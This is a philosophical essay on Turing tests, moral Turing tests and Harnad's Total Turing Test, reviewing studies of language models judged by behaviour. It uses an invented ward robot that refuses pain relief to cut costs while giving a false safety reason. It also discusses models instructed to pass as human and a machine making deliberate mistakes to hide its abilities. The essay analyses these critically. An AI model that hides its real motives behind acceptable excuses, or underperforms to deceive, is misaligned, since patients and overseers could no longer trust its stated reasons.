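# Total Turing tests and the limits of judging moral reasoning by behaviour

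## The imitation game and what it hides

The Turing test is used to judge a machine by its conversation. A person exchanges written messages with a machine and another human, without seeing either, and tries to work out which is which. If the person cannot reliably tell, the machine passes. The mathematician Alan Turing proposed the test in 1950 to replace the question of whether machines can think. Later writers adapted it to morality. Some restrict the conversation to right and wrong, and others want the machine to have a body and act in the world as people do.

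These versions rely on behavioural evidence, meaning everything an agent says and does that an outside observer can record. Such evidence is harder to rely on in moral judgement, because people usually care why someone acted as well as what they did. An agent's stated justification (the reason it gives for an act) may have nothing to do with its operative process (the steps that produced the act).

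### Turing's game

*Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Turing, 1950) begins with a party game for three people. A man and a woman sit apart from an interrogator, who knows them only as X and Y and has to say which is the woman. The man tries to mislead the interrogator. The woman tries to help, and Turing thought her best strategy was probably to tell the truth, though this helps little because the man can also write that he is the woman. They answer by teleprinter so that the interrogator can't hear their voices. Turing then replaces the man with a machine and asks whether the interrogator will be wrong as often as before. Later in the paper, a man takes the woman's part, which leads to the version most researchers now treat as standard, in which a machine and a human both claim to be the human.

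Turing also predicted that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying the players correctly after five minutes. *Who are you?* (2026) points out that this forecast was separate from his criterion, which was the comparison with the man and the woman. People nevertheless often quote the figure as the pass mark.

Turing hid the players to keep the judge's attention on intellect. He thought the game had the advantage of drawing "a fairly sharp line" between a person's physical and intellectual capacities, and he saw little point in making a thinking machine more human by dressing it in artificial flesh. He did not want to penalise a machine for failing to shine in a beauty competition, or a man for losing a race against an aeroplane. The players may therefore boast of their strength or heroism as much as they like, but the interrogator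 may not ask for a demonstration. Turing also suggested a telepathy-proof room for the players in case telepathy was real, since he considered the statistical evidence for it overwhelming.

The ban on demonstrations is fair in a test of intellect but awkward in a test of character, because a player can claim to be brave without ever having to act bravely. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad (2001) made a more general complaint in *Minds, Machines and Turing*. He agreed that looks can bias a judge, but argued that by sending the players out of the room Turing had also excluded things that matter to the comparison, both inside the players and in their outward dealings with the world. People do much more than exchange words, and Harnad doubted that their words could have the meanings they have without those other activities. He then ranked tests by how closely a candidate must resemble a human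 being, from words alone up to every physical respect.

### The veil and opacity

Here, "the veil" means whatever in a test's set-up keeps the judge from seeing the agent's identity, body or workings. Turing's veil hides all three. The labels X and Y conceal which player is the machine, the separate room conceals its body, and the interrogator receives only finished answers, with no record of how the machine reached them. An experimenter could reveal one and keep the others hidden. For example, people who use a chatbot on its website know that a machine is answering but can't see its hardware or computation. Someone watching a robot hand out pills knows it is a machine and can see its body, but can't see how it chooses the pills.

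How much a judge can learn about a machine from its behaviour depends on the machine. Turing described a wheel that clicks round by a third of a turn every second unless a lever stops it, with a lamp that lights in one of the three positions. While the lamp is dark, the wheel may be in either of the other two. An observer who knows the design can find out which by leaving the lever alone and counting the seconds until the lamp comes on. Turing also put a small program on the Manchester computer that answered any sixteen-figure number with another within two seconds. He defied anyone to learn enough from its replies to predict the reply to an untried number. The program was hidden only because observers were limited to its replies, since Turing had written it and could have shown them the listing.

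A learning machine is different, because Turing expected that its teacher would often be "very largely ignorant" of what was going on inside it, even while able to predict its behaviour to some extent. He also wanted the definition of "machine" to include devices whose builders could not satisfactorily describe how they worked, having arrived at them largely by experiment. No wall hides the machine from its teacher or builders, so removing one would not help them understand it. Opacity in this sense is a property of the agent itself, whose workings nobody can read even when the test conceals nothing.

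Large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, are learning machines in this sense. They learn from patterns in huge amounts of text and from feedback, and nobody writes out the steps they follow to reach an answer. An engineer can print every number stored in such a model and still not know why it gave one reply rather than another. Anyone who proposes to improve a Turing test by letting judges look inside the machine therefore also needs to explain how they will interpret what they find.

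### Three questions for one test

People have hoped to learn from tests of this kind whether a machine thinks, whether it has moral competence, and whether it has moral standing. Moral competence is the ability to judge and act well for relevant reasons. If a machine has moral standing, others owe it moral consideration for its own sake.

Turing's paper is about whether machines can think, a question he called "too meaningless to deserve discussion" and replaced with the imitation game. Morality comes up only briefly, when he includes telling right from wrong in a list of things people say no machine will ever do. He gave page references for the items he meant to discuss further, and this one has none. His general reply to the list was that people base such claims on the crude machines they have seen. That is a fair reason not to rule out a morally competent machine, but it doesn't help us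 recognise one.

Moral standing leads to a harder problem. Harnad argued that people really want to know whether a candidate has a mind, meaning whether it has experiences, and that no empirical test can settle this because the only way to be certain is to be the system. He nevertheless thinks that every creature with nervous tissue has a mind, and is a vegetarian for that reason.

If he is right about molluscs, we may owe them some moral consideration, though nobody would ask one to decide a hard case. A machine, by contrast, might decide hard cases well without having a mind. Some philosophers would object that nothing without a mind can act for a reason, so moral competence and moral standing may not be fully independent. Even so, answering one of these questions does not by itself answer another.

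### Two robots on a ward

An invented case shows the problem with competence. A patient in pain asks a robot working nights on a hospital ward for more painkiller. The robot refuses and says this is for the patient's safety.

Robot A considered the doses already given and judged the risk of an overdose too high. Robot B minimised the ward's spending on drugs, then composed a reason that the patient and staff would accept. Both robots refused the dose in the same words. If another dose would in fact have been dangerous, the refusal was correct, but Robot B was right only by luck, and a hospital that knew how it worked would take it off the ward.

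A test of moral competence should distinguish Robot A from Robot B. The imitation game does not, because the interrogator sees only their words, which match. Over many nights the two might behave differently, for instance when a safe dose happened to be expensive, but an interrogator at a teleprinter would not see that behaviour.

Turing had some faith in closer questioning. He compared the game, without the human competitor, to an oral examination that tests whether a student understands something or has learnt it "parrot fashion". In his example, the examiner asks the witness, who has written a sonnet, why a line has "a summer's day" and not "a spring day". The witness replies that "a spring day" would not scan. The examiner then suggests "a winter's day", which would scan, and the witness says that nobody wants to be compared to one. Such answers are good evidence that the witness understands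 the line, but poor evidence that scansion influenced the choice of words, because a witness who knew about metre could work out the point when asked. Robot B could answer an examiner's questions about overdose in the same way, using some of the pharmacology it already needed to compose its excuse.

The rules even favour a machine like Robot B, because they reward acceptable answers however the machine produces them. Turing assumed that the machine's best strategy was to give the answers a man would naturally give. He answered the objection that perfect arithmetic would reveal that it was a machine by saying that one programmed for the game would make mistakes on purpose. One of his own sample answers, the sum of 34957 and 70764, comes after a pause of about thirty seconds and is wrong by a hundred. Turing does not comment on the error, and a judge could not tell whether it was accidental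 or deliberate.

### How language models fare

Language models have become very good at this game. The most careful evidence comes from *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026), the journal version of results first circulated in 2025. Jones and Bergen recruited 126 psychology undergraduates at the University of California San Diego and 158 paid online participants. Each person played eight rounds, four as interrogator and four as the human witness. The interrogator held two text conversations at once, one with a person and one with a machine, and after at most five minutes had to say which was the person. The researchers analysed 1,023 games.

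The machines were GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o from OpenAI, Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B, and ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s included to check whether the judges were paying attention. GPT-4.5 and LLaMa played under two sets of instructions. One told the model that it was in a Turing test and should convince the interrogator it was human, and gave it some background on the game and recent news. The other added the persona of a young, introverted person who knows internet culture and uses slang. A later replication with fifteen-minute games used GPT-5 in place of GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had by then withdrawn.

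The table gives the percentage of games in which the interrogator took the machine for the human. Guessing would produce 50.

| Machine | Students, 5 min | Online participants, 5 min | Online participants, 15 min |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69 | 76 | – |
| GPT-5 with persona | – | – | 59 |
| LLaMa with persona | 45 | 65 | 56 |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28 | 42 | – |
| LLaMa without persona | 26 | 47 | – |
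| ELIZA | 18 | 27 | 17 |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17 | 25 | – |

Across both groups, interrogators picked GPT-4.5 with the persona as the human in 73 per cent of its five-minute games, significantly more often than they picked the actual human. This result is stronger than LLaMa's, whose 45 per cent among students counts as a pass only if failing to find a significant difference (P = 0.08, in 108 games) is taken to show that there was none.

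Without the persona, the two models won 36 and 38 per cent overall, and students could tell them from people, so they failed the criterion. They still fulfilled Turing's forecast, because interrogators facing them were right less than 70 per cent of the time.

Two smaller studies found similar results. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) describes a test in Finnish. Its organisers predicted before collecting data that judges would beat chance, but in 36 games the final verdict was correct 17 times, wrong 16 times and undecided 3 times. For *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (2026), 17 people and 19 language models talked in mixed groups, where everyone both judged and was judged. Participants sometimes mistook models for people, though human players still left some recognisable traces. These samples are too small to establish how often judges are fooled, but they suggest that the San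 Diego result is not limited to English or to one-to-one chat.

How the interrogators decided matters more for moral reasoning than the scores do. According to Jones and Bergen, interrogators made small talk in 61 per cent of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12 per cent. The reasons they gave for their verdicts were most often about linguistic style, such as a typo. Some judged ELIZA to be human because they did not think an AI would be so rude. Jones and Bergen conclude that the test measures how well a witness fits the interrogator's idea of a human, which is how a machine can outscore real people. In UC San Diego's press release about the study, *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Jones called the test "a game about lying for the models". The persona is an instruction to present a self that the model does not have, and the models that followed it did much better than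 those without it.

Harnad would not count any of these games as a pass, because he holds that even the words-only test has to last a lifetime. He also does not think that passing would prove that a mind is present. The philosopher John Searle argued in his Chinese Room that a program could pass without understanding a word, and Harnad considers this argument as strong as Turing's own.

In *Has AI Succeeded?* (2026), the philosopher and computer scientist William J. Rapaport doubts that there is a single Turing test. There are many such tests, and the verdict depends on the judge. An ordinary person having a friendly conversation, whom he calls credulous, will often take a language model for intelligent, but an expert who probes for weaknesses will not. He suggests asking instead whether a system consistently passes many such tests before many judges. He agrees with Turing that what intelligence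 really is matters less than whether people take a machine to be intelligent.

Rapaport says more bluntly that whether a model has passed a Turing test is irrelevant to the social and moral issues of taking its output at face value. Someone who accepts the AI-written summary at the top of their search results has acted as a credulous judge without knowing there was a test. The patient on the ward is in much the same position. The robot's explanation is one that a good nurse might give, but the patient has no evidence about how the robot reached its decision, and learning that it had once passed a Turing test would not provide any.

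## The moral Turing test and its comparative version

Jones and Bergen's interrogators mostly made small talk, and Turing's rules don't require anyone to discuss right and wrong. In 2000, Colin Allen, Gary Varner and Jason Zinser proposed a version of the game that does. Their paper, *Prolegomena to Any Future Artificial Moral Agent*, is about what it would take to build a machine that acts morally, and they suggested the test as a way to recognise one.

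### A way round moral theory

Testing whether a machine is moral requires a standard, and philosophers have not agreed on one. Utilitarians hold that the right act is the one that does the most good overall, whatever the agent was thinking, while Kantians care which principle the agent acted on and whether everyone could act on it. Allen and his colleagues wrote that, on Kant's view, a builder would have to give the machine specific cognitive processes and make them part of how it decides. Utilitarianism has no such requirement, so a utilitarian and a Kantian could agree on every fact about a machine and still disagree about whether it was moral.

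The moral Turing test (MTT) was supposed to bypass this disagreement. It keeps the set-up of Turing's game but restricts the conversation to morality. If interrogators cannot identify the machine more often than chance, the machine counts as a moral agent by this criterion. Nobody has to define morality, because the human player serves as the standard.

In *Information, Ethics, and Computers*, Bernd Carsten Stahl (2004) doubted that even people would reliably pass the test. One observer may approve of behaviour that another condemns, and some decent people argue badly. These problems matter more when the judge has to say which player is morally better than when the judge only has to identify the machine. An interrogator who disagrees with both players about euthanasia can still try to work out which is human, and bad arguments may help, since people often make them.

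### The machine that is too good

One objection Allen and his colleagues raised to their own proposal was that a conversation favours whoever is good at giving reasons, when what someone does may matter more. They therefore suggested replacing the conversation with pairs of descriptions. Each pair describes a real, morally significant action by a human and one by a machine, with identifying details removed, and the interrogator has to pick out the machine.

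A machine might also be easy to spot because it consistently acts better than a person would. Suppose a nurse and a robot each look after a patient who rings the bell every ten minutes all night. By four in the morning the nurse is short with him, while the robot is as kind as it was at midnight. An interrogator who read descriptions of their behaviour would identify the robot at once, and the robot would fail the test because it was kinder. Turing's machine could disguise its skill at arithmetic by making mistakes on purpose. A robot using the same strategy here would occasionally be rude to patients.

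In the comparative moral Turing test (cMTT), the judge still reads anonymous descriptions but has to say whether one agent is less moral than the other. The machine passes if judges do not rate it the less moral agent. The patient robot would pass easily. However, the disagreement about moral theory returns, because a utilitarian and a Kantian may read the same descriptions and rank the agents differently.

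The pass mark also depends on the human in the comparison. If that human is a careless nurse, a careless machine can pass. Gerdes and Øhrstrøm (2015), in *Issues in Robot Ethics Seen through the Lens of a Moral Turing Test*, argue that people will reasonably demand more of robots than of each other. They treat the cMTT as a risk assessment tool that engineers could use to find out whether a robot is unfailingly more moral than people across a range of situations. A robot that did better than the nurse on ninety-nine nights but gave a fatal dose on the hundredth would fail that standard, and no hospital would keep it, even though its average would be excellent.

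### What the descriptions leave out

The two ward robots refused a painkiller in the same words, Robot A because of the risk of an overdose and Robot B to save money. The conversational MTT would not reveal Robot B's motive, because if an interrogator asked when a carer should refuse a painkiller, Robot B would cite the risk of an overdose and not mention the drugs budget.

In the cMTT, the judge might read that a patient in pain asked for another dose and the carer refused. If the dose was dangerous, Robot A, Robot B and a good nurse would all refuse, so the judge has no grounds for ranking them. Over many nights, though, a safe dose will eventually be expensive, and the nurse will give it while Robot B refuses. The judge will then mark Robot B down, as long as the description mentions that the dose was safe. The cMTT can therefore detect a bad motive only when it leads to a bad act.

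Leaving out reasons can also be unfair to Robot A. Suppose it refuses an ordinary dose because the patient's notes list another drug that would be dangerous in combination with it. A judge who reads only that the carer refused an ordinary dose to someone in pain will think this callous. Adding Robot A's reason would correct that judgement, but then it would be fair to add Robot B's reason too, which is false.

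In an example from Stahl, someone pushes an old lady off the pavement and into the street. The push may be a rescue from a reckless skater, a favour she asked for, or an attempt to get her run over by a lorry. It may also matter whether she got across safely, or whether a bird startled the person who pushed her. Stahl argued that no algorithm can settle in advance which of these endless facts are relevant. He was writing about computers, but whoever writes the descriptions for a cMTT faces the same difficulty. By choosing which facts to include, the writer does much of the moral judging before the judge sees the description.

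Like Thomas Arnold and Matthias Scheutz before them, Thomas and Hussain (2023) object in *Moral Attribution in Moral Turing Test* that neither version tests whether a machine performs moral acts. They distinguish attributing morality from acting morally, since a person can correctly say that helping others is good but never help anyone. This objection is strong against the conversational test but weaker against the versions that use descriptions, because Allen and his colleagues specified acts that the agents had actually carried out. Experimenters therefore have to keep to that condition and not substitute a machine's account of what it would do.

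### GPT-4 against the undergraduates

*Designing and Applying a Moral Turing Test* (2021) describes an attempt to turn the idea into a test that researchers could administer, although no machine took it. It features a fictional healthcare robot, Aimer, which lives with a boy named Minho. When Minho, who has tooth decay, asks for candy, Aimer brings it. His family press the robot's "dislike" button, and the next day it refuses. Minho then tells it to secretly bring him a neighbour's candy, and it refuses again.

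The researchers asked 422 schoolchildren in Seoul, aged about ten, what they would do in Aimer's place and why. The reasons they could choose from included that the parents had forbidden it and that stealing is wrong. A future robot would pass the test if it responded much as the children did. The test therefore considers reasons as well as actions again, but a robot that selects "it is not right to steal" only gives another stated justification. Ten-year-olds are also an odd standard for a machine that looks after people's health.

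GPT-4, then OpenAI's most powerful model and now long out of date, was the first language model tested in this way. In *Attributions toward Artificial Agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024) began by asking 68 students on an introductory philosophy course to explain in a few sentences why each of ten acts was or was not wrong. Five were moral transgressions, such as robbing a man at gunpoint, and five broke social conventions, such as wearing a T-shirt to a funeral. Trained raters chose the best student answer for each act.

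GPT-4 answered the same questions, and the researchers kept its first answer each time. They limited its answers to 600 characters because they had been much longer than the students'. They also corrected the grammar in both sets of answers and cut phrases such as "In my opinion", which GPT-4 had used to begin almost every answer.

A sample of 299 American adults, representative in age, gender and ethnicity, completed the survey, and the researchers analysed the answers of the 286 who passed the attention checks. Participants first compared the passages in each pair on ten questions, such as which author was more virtuous and which passage they agreed with more. They had not been told that a machine was involved, and when the researchers asked who they thought had written the passages, only seven guessed that some came from a machine. The researchers then revealed that a chatbot had written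 one passage in each pair and asked participants to identify which one.

GPT-4 did well in the blind comparison. A participant's score on each question was the number of pairs in which they chose GPT-4 minus the number in which they chose the students, so it could run from -10 to 10. The median was 3 for intelligence, 2 for rationality and agreement, and 1 for virtue, trustworthiness, fairness and being a better person. There was no reliable difference in compassion, emotion or bias. The researchers report a large effect for overall quality because the preference was consistent across participants, but the typical margin was small.

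GPT-4 did worse once participants knew to look for its passages. They identified them about 71 per cent of the time, and four in five participants were right in more than half of the pairs. Accuracy ranged from 58 per cent for the pair about arson to 82 per cent for the pair about trying on a shirt in a shop. The researchers had predicted that people would do no better than chance. By their standards, GPT-4 failed the MTT but passed the cMTT with the same ten passages.

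Aharoni and colleagues suggest that participants may have recognised GPT-4's answers because they were too good, a problem that Allen and his colleagues had foreseen. Seventy per cent of participants cited word choice, and as many cited length, since GPT-4's answers averaged 405 characters and the students' 324. Many also said that the machine's passages were more rational or less emotional. Participants gave these explanations after the researchers had revealed the machine's involvement, so they may not describe how anyone identified it.

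One of the study's results counts against the idea that participants identified GPT-4 by the quality of its answers. They preferred its answers more strongly for moral transgressions than for breaches of convention, so if they had relied on quality, they should have identified it more accurately in the moral cases. Instead, they were slightly more accurate in the conventional ones. The difference is small and there were only five acts of each kind, but it suggests that style may have mattered at least as much as quality.

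The claim that GPT-4 passed the cMTT needs a larger qualification. Allen and his colleagues designed that test to compare what agents do rather than the reasons they give. Here people compared short written explanations of what was wrong with somebody else's behaviour, so GPT-4 won on the reasons it gave. The MTT result is also limited, because nobody could question GPT-4 and it was not instructed to imitate a person. Aharoni and colleagues acknowledge that such an instruction might have made it harder to detect, and the later success of GPT-4.5 with a persona makes that quite likely.

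### What the raters were rating

In the passages about the armed robbery, the student wrote that the robber had hurt an innocent, hard-working man to feed his addiction. GPT-4 wrote that he had violated the victim's right to safety and personal autonomy, and that spending the money on drugs would perpetuate a cycle of harm. Both said the robbery was wrong, as almost anyone would, so participants could learn very little about whether either author could tell right from wrong in a difficult case. They could only judge who had expressed the obvious answer better and guess from a paragraph who was the better person.

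Their answers to the ten questions were also consistent enough for the researchers to average them into a single score. This suggests that many people formed one general impression of each passage and applied it to intelligence, fairness and virtue. Aharoni and colleagues do not conclude that GPT-4 had moral intelligence. They point out that criminal psychopaths can also distinguish moral transgressions from conventional ones. GPT-4 received high marks for rationality but not for compassion, which they compare with the saying that psychopaths "know the words but not the music".

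They suggested a harder comparison, with people trained in ethics. Danica Dillion and colleagues made such a comparison in *AI Language Model Rivals Expert Ethicist in Perceived Moral Expertise* (2025). Americans rated advice from GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah's advice in his *New York Times* column, The Ethicist. Appiah sets a high standard for comparison, and people write to him about harder questions than whether armed robbery is wrong.

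The word "perceived" in the title is important, however, because a reader's preference for one answer to a hard question shows only which answer that reader found more convincing. To judge whether it was better advice, we would need a standard of good advice, which the MTT was supposed to make unnecessary.

Lay ratings are better evidence of how much influence a machine might have. Aharoni's participants preferred a chatbot's moral explanations without knowing that a chatbot had written them. They then said that they were fairly unlikely to ask a chatbot for moral advice, and they doubted that a computer would ever surpass people in moral intelligence. A hospital could use ratings like these to predict whether patients would believe Robot B's excuses, and a high score would be cause for concern.

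### Whether a pass is enough

A philosopher can accept these experimental findings and still defend the test. In *The Moral Turing Test*, Einar Duenger Bohn (2024) argues that it is a good sufficiency test for whether an artificial intelligence acts morally. Passing such a test shows that a machine acts morally, but failing it does not show that the machine doesn't. The superior machine is therefore much less of a problem, because the robot identified by its patience may still act morally. Diane Proudfoot criticised Bohn's position the same year in *Turing's Test vs the Moral Turing Test*, and he replied in *In Defense of the Moral Turing Test* (2025).

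The best case for treating behaviour as sufficient evidence starts from how we judge one another. Nobody has ever inspected a colleague's motives directly. We call her honest because she has told us the truth for years, even when it was to her disadvantage, and we would think it insulting to ask for further proof. If a machine did as well however closely we questioned it, it would be fair to ask why it should meet a stricter standard.

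I doubt that this argument carries over from Turing's test to a moral conversation.

Answering hard questions well is intelligent behaviour, so a witness who keeps doing it, about a sonnet for example, has shown at least some intelligence. The same witness could answer hard questions about kindness without doing anything kind. Conversation does involve a few moral acts, such as telling the truth, but an imitation game is poor evidence of a machine's honesty because the machine's task is to pass itself off as human.

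A defender of the test could reply by widening it to include conduct, and Robot B would fail on the night when the safe dose was expensive. The longer and more varied the test, the harder it is for a machine like Robot B to pass. But this defence relies on a test far more demanding than comparing ten pairs of paragraphs, and nobody has run such a test.

### Inner life and meaning

Gerdes and Øhrstrøm ask whether it matters that the MTT ignores the machine's inner workings. They take seriously the case against the test, which draws on Aristotle's distinction between being good and merely acting well, and on Kant's view that a moral act must come from a sense of duty. James Moor reserves the term "full ethical agent" for beings with consciousness, intentions and free will. He places "explicit ethical agents" one step below. These machines can reason about ethics in a limited area, but they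 do so because they are programmed to, not because they want to.

Gerdes and Øhrstrøm accept that a robot could pass the moral Turing test (MTT) without free will, and they call a pass only an early step towards an artificial moral agent. They think this is enough for engineers to work with for now. They argue that we can judge both people and robots only by their performance, so builders should aim for moral behaviour that they can test. Their example is a woman whom we call generous because she "acts out of generosity".

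That example counts against their view, because "out of generosity" describes a motive. If we learnt that she gave only to reduce her tax bill, we would stop calling her generous, even though the gifts would be the same. We use her behaviour as evidence of why she gives, and we can change our minds if we find better evidence.

People could also judge the robot they propose by more than its performance. It would represent its possible futures as branches and evaluate them by explicit logical rules about obligation, which an engineer could read. Their argument therefore suits an opaque machine better than their own design. They also concede that someone will probably always be able to find a case outside the area a robot was built for in which it fails, so even a good pass on a hospital ward would be little evidence of how the robot would behave elsewhere.

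*Moral Machines and the Threat of Ethical Nihilism* raises the related worry that the meaning of "moral" could narrow if people came to use the word to mean passing an MTT. Our idea of thinking has already narrowed to something that machines can do, so we now call phones and cars smart without supposing that they are thoughtful or wise.

Stahl's main objection is that computers do not grasp meaning. He defines information as data with meaning, and argues that a moral agent needs information in this sense to understand its situation. Following Wittgenstein, he holds that the meaning of a word is its use in the language, so a machine that understood moral words would have to take part in using and developing them. In 2004 he thought computers could not do this and expected them to fail the MTT for the foreseeable future. He limited this claim to the computers of the time, and said he had no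 proof that machines could never understand meaning.

He also conceded that a machine able to pass the ordinary Turing test could probably pass the moral one. GPT-4.5 has since passed the ordinary test, so his forecast now looks wrong. The objection is harder to dismiss. Language models may have gained some grasp of meaning from the enormous amount of human language they learn from, which Wittgenstein's remark might allow. Or a machine may be able to pass without grasping meaning, in which case passing shows less than Stahl assumed. He foresaw that even if a machine passed, people would still have to debate whether it was a moral agent.

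Stahl's point about relevance has held up best. When GPT-4 explained what was wrong with the armed robbery, someone had already reduced the event to one sentence containing only the relevant facts, including the gun and the motive. A robot on a ward would have to work out for itself whether a patient's breathing, a chart, a relative's complaint or another bell ringing down the corridor bears on the next dose. Stahl thought that people can do this because they are in the situation. He concluded that a machine would need a body and emotions, and would have to learn among people, much as a child does.

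## The Total Turing Test and the levels of likeness

In *Other Bodies, Other Minds*, Harnad (1991) hoped to explain the human mind by building something that could do whatever people do, not only talk. The candidate in his Total Turing Test (TTT) is therefore a robot. It must do everything people can do, among real objects and real people, and do it so much like a person that nobody can tell the difference. It must hold a conversation, but also find a lost key and notice that a guest is cold. Stahl argued thirteen years later that a moral machine would need a body, but for different reasons.

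### More than words, for a lifetime

*The Turing Test Is Not A Trick* (Harnad, 1992) uses the example of a flower enclosed with a birthday letter to a pen-pal to show how much of ordinary life the written test misses. If the pen-pal is a computer that only exchanges text, it can't tell you what colour the flower was, or even that there was one, unless your letter mentions it. Many current chatbots accept photographs and could name the flower, but a judge who sends photographs is no longer testing words alone. Harnad later pointed out that a computer with sensors attached is also no longer just a computer.

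By 1991 Harnad thought that a machine's looks were less likely to bias a judge than in Turing's day, because cinema audiences had grown fond of tin robots. The robot in the TTT need not look human, so the shape of its nose does not matter. Its facial expressions count, however, because making them is something people do.

As with the written test, a pass has to last a lifetime. Harnad dismissed percentages in Turing tests as "numerology" and compared the task to building an aeroplane. A machine that can taxi along a runway and fall off a cliff has not partly succeeded in flying. Fooling most judges for one evening is not enough, because the machine must really have the capacity. The candidate also has to convince more than one correspondent, because real pen-pals can write to anyone. No judge can wait a lifetime for a verdict, so any actual trial tests only a sample of the capacity that the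 definition requires in full.

Finally, people must have built the candidate, because Harnad was testing theories of how minds work. If a stranger on a train passed the test, we would learn nothing about how minds work, because nobody knows how the stranger works.

### From toy models to T5

Harnad later placed the TTT in the middle of a scale. The small t in its lowest level, t1, stands for "toy".

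| Level | What the candidate must match | What still distinguishes it from a person |
|---|---|---|
| t1 | A fragment of what people do, such as playing chess | Nearly everything else |
| T2 | All that people can do in written words | It may have no body and no senses |
| T3 (the TTT) | All that people can do with words and bodies | Its internal workings |
| T4 | The internal workings too, including those of the nerve cells | The materials |
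| T5 | Every physical respect, down to the last electron | Nothing physical |

T3 roughly covers the candidate's outside, and T4 adds the inside. Blushing and a racing heart belong to T3, because other people can detect them. At T4 the candidate must also have the right electrical activity in its brain, and it must lose its speech after a kick to the left side of the head but not the right.

Harnad presents the levels as steps that leave fewer rival explanations of the data. Philosophers of science say that evidence underdetermines a theory when other theories fit it equally well. Most of the many ways to build a chess-playing machine have nothing to do with how people play. Far fewer designs could also hold a conversation and cook a meal. Harnad compares modelling one ability alone to looking for laws of motion that cover only some movements of some objects. A physicist could invent any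 number of such laws, and almost all would fail when applied to the remaining movements.

Even physicists who had accounted for every observation might be left with several complete theories and no experiment to choose between them. Harnad thinks that much uncertainty is acceptable in a theory of the mind. In his view, T2 leaves too many rival theories, while T4 and T5 are stricter than the task requires. He offers what he calls a guess that T3 is about strict enough, because natural selection worked under similar limits, favouring animals for what they did. Nobody has built a T3 robot to check this.

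### Searle's argument, step by step

His reason for rejecting T2 comes from Searle's Chinese Room, which runs as follows.

1. A computer program passes T2 in Chinese. It corresponds with Chinese speakers for a lifetime, and none of them suspects that it is not a person.
2. If the computer understands Chinese, it does so because it runs this program. The physical details of whatever runs the program make no difference.
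3. Searle, who knows no Chinese, can therefore take the computer's place. He follows the same rules by hand, recognising the symbols by their shapes and sending back whichever symbols the rules prescribe.
4. Searle still understands no Chinese.
5. Running the program is therefore not enough for understanding, in Searle or in the computer.

The second premise is computationalism, the theory that mental states are computational states. Normally nobody can check whether a computer has a mind, because that would require being the computer. This is the other-minds problem. But if only the program matters, Searle can run it himself and report whether he understands Chinese. Harnad regards this as the one exception to the problem. The argument shows only that running the program would not make the computer understand Chinese. The computer might still understand it for some other reason, as a stone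 might.

The best-known reply to Searle's Chinese Room argument is that Searle is only one part of a system, and the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answered that he could memorise the rules, so that the whole system would be inside his head. Some critics then suggested that a second mind would arise there that did understand Chinese. Harnad can't rule this out by logic, but he asks whether we would expect a second mind in someone who had learnt by rote to solve quadratic equations without knowing what they meant.

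In *Reaping the Whirlwind* (1993), Larry Hauser attacks the fourth premise instead. He argues that a person who conversed fluently in Chinese by applying millions of memorised rules would be so unlike anyone we know that we can't say what doing this would feel like. The person might well report understanding Chinese. Even if the person denied it, Hauser would not treat the denial as final, since people are often wrong about what goes on in their own minds. His criticism is fair, because the argument relies heavily on one imagined report.

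At T3 the argument changes, because a robot has to see. Harnad asks what Searle would have to do to take such a robot's place. If Searle is given the symbols that the robot's cameras produce, he is not doing everything the robot does, so his failure to see proves nothing. If he does the cameras' work by looking at the objects himself, he sees them, so he still hasn't done the robot's whole job without seeing. A program can run on any suitable hardware, but turning light into signals requires a physical device, just as flying requires more than a simulation of an aeroplane.

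Hauser raised a third possibility, that Searle could do the work of the robot's cameras as if he had blindsight. Some people with brain damage have this condition, and can answer questions about objects in front of them while insisting that they see nothing. If blindsight is a kind of seeing, Searle in the room might have a kind of understanding. If it is not, he has done the robot's job without seeing, and T3 is as vulnerable to his argument as T2.

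Harnad replied that Searle's method works only on a pure program, and a robot with a body is not one. Searle's argument therefore doesn't apply to T3, but only because nobody can carry out his experiment on such a robot. This gives no reason to think that a robot that passed T3 would really see.

### Words and what they stand for

Harnad's second argument for the body doesn't depend on Searle's report. Someone trying to learn Chinese as a first language from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese would find that every definition leads to more symbols they don't understand. Harnad calls this the symbol grounding problem. To understand the symbols, the learner needs to connect at least some of them to things by some means other than definitions.

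He thinks people do this with their senses and hands. A child learns to tell horses from other things by dealing with them, and then learns the name. Once enough words are grounded this way, people can learn the rest through language. Someone who can already recognise horses and stripes can learn what a zebra is from a sentence. The speaker has to make the connection between words and things. When a pen-pal program writes about horses, the reader makes that connection, much as with a printed page.

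Harnad predicted from this that a machine could pass the written test only if it also had the abilities that the robot test requires. His evidence was that many animals can get about in the world without language, but none has language without that ability. He found it hard to imagine a machine that could chat coherently about objects indefinitely on the basis of "hearsay".

### Nine friends

Harnad uses a thought experiment to argue for stopping at T3. You learn that engineers built nine of your close friends, whom you have known for forty years. Three are T3 robots, which behave just as people do but do not bleed. Three reach T4. Surgeons could swap parts of their brains with parts of yours, but their parts are synthetic and their blood is the wrong kind. The last three reach T5 and have the same molecules as you. They differ from one another only because the physicists who helped design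 them believed in different final theories of physics, one of which includes unobservable quarks.

Someone now asks you which of the nine can safely lose their civil rights.

Harnad's answer is none of them. All nine have shared your life and cried when you hurt them, and he thinks that learning about their blood gives you no better reason to doubt their minds than learning about the physicists' quarks. Some details of the brain must matter to having a mind and others must not, but we can find out which only through behaviour. A doctor might take activity in one brain region as a sign that an unresponsive patient is conscious, but she can trust that sign only if earlier patients who showed it woke up and repeated what people had said at the bedside. Brain science may help engineers build a T3 robot, for instance by revealing that some chemical is indispensable, but they would still have to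 judge their success by whether the robot passed T3.

This point about brain evidence is strong when we ask whether someone has experiences, but weaker when we ask why a robot refused a painkiller. An engineer could trace the cause of the refusal without knowing whether the robot feels anything.

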